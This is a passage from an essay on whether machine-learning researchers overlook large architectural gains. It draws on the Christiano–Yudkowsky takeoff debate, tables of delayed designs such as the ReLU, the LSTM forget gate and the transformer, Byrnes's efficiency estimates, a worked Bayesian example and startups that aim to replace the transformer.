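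Yudkowsky replied that there are many more ideas as useful as the ReLU or the transformer, but that researchers may prefer work with more predictable results to searching for such ideas. His examples of large jumps included the Wright brothers' airplane, the transformer and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The ideas in AlphaFold 2 had precedents across the field, but in Yudkowsky's view only DeepMind knew how to combine them. ConvNeXt is a similar but smaller case, because researchers had studied its parts separately for years before anyone combined them.

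Christiano conceded that the transformer was evidence against the claim. The 2017 paper seemed to show that the transformer needed about 100 times less compute than earlier systems to translate English into German, and 10 times less for French. A reader who rechecked the figures calculated reductions ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the method of calculation. Later experiments on small language models found a reduction of 8 to 29 times, still well above Christiano's limit of four.

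### What a delay can reveal

A good design may be unused for one of three reasons: nobody has thought of it, nobody has tested the published idea properly, with suitable settings and enough compute, or the chips or data it needs have not existed. Only the first two reasons suggest that researchers have not searched thoroughly.

Researchers had already thought of the revived designs, so the delays are mainly evidence of how thoroughly researchers test known designs. They provide little evidence of how many good designs nobody has thought of, except where a design was missing a modification it needed. The LSTM, for example, needed a forget gate, and nobody published one until 2000.

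Rereading old papers and retraining their networks with current methods makes sense if poor testing is the main obstacle to further gains, but it will help much less if the main obstacle is a shortage of new ideas. This approach worked well for the tuned LSTMs of 2017.

### Avoidable delays compared

The table sorts the main cases by length of avoidable delay. The transformer's delay is measured from 2014, when researchers were starting to add attention to recurrent networks.

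| Design or change | Avoidable delay | What was missing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule in small networks | most of 30 years | combining two published ideas | unknown for the tasks of the time |
| Polynomial memory of state-space models | about 20 years | working out the formula | unknown for the tasks of the time |
| ReLU | at least 12 years | a test | large in one four-layer network, small in the 1989 digit reader |
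| LSTM forget gate | about 9 years | the idea | large on endless streams, but no contest wins for nine more years |
| ConvNeXt's changes to convolutional networks | about 5 years | testing them together | 2 to 3 points of accuracy |
| Delta rule in large language models | 3 to 7 years | a parallel algorithm | about a third less training text, in a hybrid |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | about 4 years | a test at scale | 2 to 7 times less training compute |
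| Convolutional networks for photographs | 2 to 5 years | a test at scale | 15 percent error instead of 26 |
| Transformer | at most 3 years | the idea of dropping recurrence | 8 to 29 times less compute in small runs |

The designs with the largest known gains had short avoidable delays, as one would expect if researchers search hardest where the benefit is greatest. This rough pattern supports Christiano's view. But nobody knows how much the first two ideas would have helped in the 1990s, and a better memory might have drawn more people to neural networks at a time when many were leaving.

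Christiano's limit of a fourfold gain has mostly held, at least for training, among the published designs covered here since 2021. Even the 2.5-fold gain that Kimi reports for K3 comes partly from better data and training. Savings on very long texts have been larger. For example, MiniMax cut compute per token twentyfold at a million tokens. But few people had worked on texts that long before, and Christiano expected large gains in neglected areas.

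### A world without transformers

Soon after the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano and the writer Gwern Branwen discussed how long the field would have had to wait for something as good as the transformer if nobody had invented it in 2017.

Branwen argued that progress would have stalled without transformers. Almost nobody had trained a recurrent network with more than 100 million weights, because larger ones hardly improved. OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of its language model GPT-3, seen poor results and given up. Other companies would then not have built the large models they made in response to GPT-3. Branwen did not consider this speculation, since no recurrent network that scaled well had appeared.

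Christiano replied that nobody can observe what would have happened without transformers, because the people who worked on them would have done other research instead. The answer also depends on how one imagines a world without transformers. LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, so it could be a world where nobody invented attention, or one where researchers used attention widely but never tried it without recurrence. Christiano considered some of these versions too implausible to be interesting.

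Recurrent networks that scale have appeared since then, including Apple's LSTM-style networks, so Branwen was probably wrong about what recurrent networks can do. But most of the other parts of Apple's networks come from the transformer, so they don't show that anyone would soon have built a recurrent network that scales without it.

Forethought gives another reason to side with Christiano. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a good version at 2026 budgets might be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a very badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient. Those figures extrapolate far beyond any measurement, but even a much smaller gap would be hard to miss. Many groups were already running systems that would have been something like a transformer without the recurrence. A delay of more than a few years therefore seems unlikely.

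*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a comment in which Branwen describes progress as a series of S-shaped curves, where each method improves quickly and then levels off. The overall trend continues only if someone finds the next method in time. For example, Go programs that relied on tree search alone had stagnated before AlphaGo. A smooth trend therefore doesn't prove that researchers search thoroughly, because they may so far have found each new method in time by luck.

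### Near the ceiling of the current approach

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses language models as a test case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). Byrnes leans toward the view that people who try to do something with machine learning quickly come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that thousands of person-years of further work would uncover many more improvements, which together would make training orders of magnitude more efficient.

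Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. The estimate includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and a guess of 2 for improvements that earlier studies left out. Their product is at most 9. The factor for mixture-of-experts layers may be too low, since Ant Group's team found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs, which would raise the total to about 21.

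As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the factor might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
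| More efficient use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that the view is compatible with the fall in cost. Still, they suggest that a large fall in cost is not good evidence that researchers have overlooked many architectures.

Researchers did make one costly mistake, the 2020 rule that favored larger models over more training text. Byrnes suggests that the correction probably took until 2022 because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. If so, researchers corrected it at about the time it began to matter.

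Byrnes's estimate excludes two kinds of progress, which limits how well it applies to revived designs. Byrnes puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category and does not try to quantify them, though much of the value of delta-rule layers comes from handling long texts. Byrnes also excludes paradigm shifts, in which researchers try something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. Convolutional networks were arguably such a shift for people who designed image features by hand. A field can therefore find nearly all the improvements available within its current approach and still neglect a better one.

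### How more compute opens up new designs

In Forethought's model, a thorough search could still produce long delays if improvements save a larger share of compute at larger budgets. Each increase in compute then opens a new pool of designs that were not worth using before. If improvements instead save the same share at any budget, researchers draw from a single pool, and extra compute helps only by letting them run more experiments.

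More compute also makes those designs easier to recognize. A badly chosen learning rate can easily make a design that saves 10 percent of the compute look worse than its rival, but a design that needs only a tenth of the compute will probably perform better even in a careless test.

Forethought illustrates the effect with the earlier version of the measurements that compared LSTMs with transformers. With the actual growth in compute, the projected gain from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold, which means efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months, and most of it would still have come from the transformer.

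This model fits mixture-of-experts layers and the transformer well, since both became much more useful as compute budgets grew. It doesn't explain why researchers were slow to adopt the ReLU or the forget gate, which could have helped small networks. The model also implies that past searches are a poor guide to future ones. Researchers may have explored the designs that suit $10^{20}$ FLOPs quite thoroughly, but they have had little time to explore those that only become useful at $10^{26}$.

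### How much a few delays should change one's mind

An example with made-up numbers shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that researchers search thoroughly. If they do, a good published design has a 10 percent chance of an avoidable delay of five years or more, compared with 40 percent if they don't.

This person picks ten good designs at random and finds that four of them had such a delay. To see how much this favors a patchy search, divide the probability of the result under a patchy search by its probability under a thorough one:

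$$\frac{0.4^4\times 0.6^6}{0.1^4\times 0.9^6}\approx 22$$

A person who was 80 percent confident in a thorough search (odds of 4 to 1) is now about 15 percent confident (odds of 4 to 22).

But nobody picked the famous cases at random. Suppose instead that historians looked through 40 good designs and wrote about four with long delays, without reporting how many others there were. We would then know only that at least four of the 40 had long delays. A thorough search would produce four long delays on average, and at least four 58 percent of the time. A patchy search would almost certainly produce at least four. The ratio is now $1/0.58\approx1.7$, and the person should still be 70 percent confident.

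Christiano's claim is about large gains. If the delayed designs offered only small ones, even a thorough search might miss them 30 percent of the time.

| Evidence | How many times likelier if the search is patchy | Confidence in a thorough search |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| 4 long delays among 10 random designs | 22 | 15% |
| The same, but only for small gains | 1.25 | 76% |
| At least 4 among 40 designs | 1.7 | 70% |
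| At least 4 among 100 designs | 1.01 | 80% |

The real evidence resembles the last three rows more than the second. The famous cases come from a large but unknown number of good designs that researchers have published. The cases are also not independent, because the unpopularity of neural networks before 2012 contributed to several of them. A handful of famous delays should therefore make someone who believes researchers search thoroughly only slightly less confident.

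### Whether the past still applies

Far fewer people worked on neural networks in the 1990s than do today, so the long delays from that decade hardly contradict the claim that researchers search crowded fields thoroughly. Recent delays, such as DeltaNet's three-year wait for a parallel algorithm, have been shorter, but they could not have been much longer. By 2026, researchers can have neglected a 2021 design for at most five years, and a list of revivals leaves out any design they are still neglecting.

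Researchers also search less widely than one would expect from their number. If a thousand teams each change one detail of the same transformer, they learn a lot about transformers but very little about other architectures. The makers of large open models borrow layers from one another and have settled on nearly the same ratio of fixed-memory layers to attention layers.

Christiano's claim is hard to test because the result depends on what counts as a field. Computer vision was crowded in 2012, but few people were training deep convolutional networks on photographs, so AlexNet was a large jump in either a crowded field or a small one, depending on where one draws the boundary. Christiano accepted that AlexNet and the transformer were both big wins by comparatively small groups, and expected later wins to be smaller. A fair test of that prediction requires defining the field before the next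 surprise, since afterward someone can nearly always find a subfield that was small enough to fit the claim.

Researchers might also miss a good design without being careless because full-sized tests take so much compute. A laboratory can use the compute for one full-sized training run to test a thousand designs in runs a thousandth of the size. The small tests cover more ideas, but they can lead researchers to reject a design that would win at full size. They can also make a design look better than it proves to be at full size, as MiniMax found with its linear-attention hybrid.

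When tests are this expensive, even a large gain may be expensive to find. That is compatible with Christiano's claim that competitors have already found the easy improvements. Many improvements may remain, but a newcomer with a small budget should not expect to find them easily.

Finally, old ideas look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Gwern's essay *You Could’ve Invented Transformers* proposes a teaching history in which each step follows naturally from the one before, from counting short sequences of words, to networks that slide across a text, to attention. The essay acknowledges that this history is imaginary and that the real transformer came from a huge amount of trial and error. One step in the imaginary history leading to the 2017 transformer is MLP-Mixer, which dates from 2021.

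Estimates of avoidable delay need the same caution. The forget gate was one of many possible changes that might have fixed the problem Hochreiter noted in 1991, though it now seems the obvious one. Some of his training runs took up to a week, so trying 100 changes once each on a single workstation could have taken nearly two years. Even allowing for that search, some of the nine-year delay would have been avoidable. This excuse is weaker for the ReLU, because a programmer can switch to it by changing one line of code.

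### Companies founded to replace the transformer

Investors have begun to fund wider searches. Fortune (2024) reported that the startup Symbolica had launched with $33 million to create an architecture that would improve on the transformer. According to The Decoder, Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to develop systems that need far less training data. The company estimates that people learn from 100,000 to a million times less data than current models do. Axios reported in August 2026 that another startup, Core Automation, was seeking up to $500 million.

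Core Automation's founders are Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company wants architectures that scale better than transformers. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Tworek complains mainly that today's models stop learning once they are released. Anil adds that a transformer passes each input through a fixed number of layers, at most about a hundred. On hard problems it has to write out long chains of intermediate steps, which is slow and expensive. Neither founder thinks the next design must discard the transformer entirely.

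Even the search for alternatives is clustered, with Core Automation, Adaption Labs and Pathway all pursuing models that keep learning. Sara Hooker, who proposed the hardware lottery, now has Adaption Labs. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year because of "saturation in the architecture". Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, interviews the head of Pathway, which is working on models that learn from experience.

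These companies show that some people with inside knowledge of leading laboratories believe a much better design is possible, but not that one exists. An investor who puts in $500 million and expects success to be worth $50 billion breaks even at a 1 percent chance of success. Most of the money has also gone to new goals, such as learning after release, rather than to doing the transformer's current job more cheaply. Accelerated Understanding's work is even harder to compare directly with the transformer. According to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), the company replaces the transformer with a design called a neural operator, but uses it to predict physical processes instead of language.

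Designs with published comparisons provide better evidence. In a transformer, each layer stores knowledge in its own weights. Mobius, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts that knowledge in one pool that all the layers share. According to 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), a Mobius model with 7 billion weights used 60 percent of a transformer's training data to reach about the same score on the MMLU exam. A larger version was almost four times as efficient at producing answers, with no loss of accuracy. These gains are useful, but the 40 percent reduction in data is still below Christiano's limit. It is too early to tell whether the advantage grows or shrinks in models with trillions of weights.

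### How large the overlooked gains might be

There is good evidence that researchers overlook useful designs. The ReLU and the forget gate needed no new chips or data, but both took years to come into use. The evidence that researchers overlook designs with very large gains is much weaker, because the designs with the largest known gains were widely used within a few years of becoming practical.

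The gains from small improvements tend to overlap, so even a large number of overlooked designs could offer little benefit. If the savings multiplied, a hundred neglected changes that each saved 5 percent of training compute would make training about 170 times as efficient. But recent improvements to the transformer produced only a small gain when combined.

An overlooked design would cause a sudden jump in AI ability only if its gain were large and people could put it to use quickly. The revivals give little reason to expect that, since most designs needed years of further changes after researchers returned to them. The delta rule reappeared in 2021 and reached very large language models only in 2025 and 2026. The next case could go faster, because laboratories now have enough compute to train a promising design at full size soon after finding it, and a gain that grows with compute would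 be large from the start. Byrnes expects a sudden jump if a new approach replaces language models, because he thinks it would need little compute or training data and researchers would quickly bring it close to its maximum performance. But that forecast depends mainly on what the new approach is like, and the history of delayed designs is weak evidence about that.
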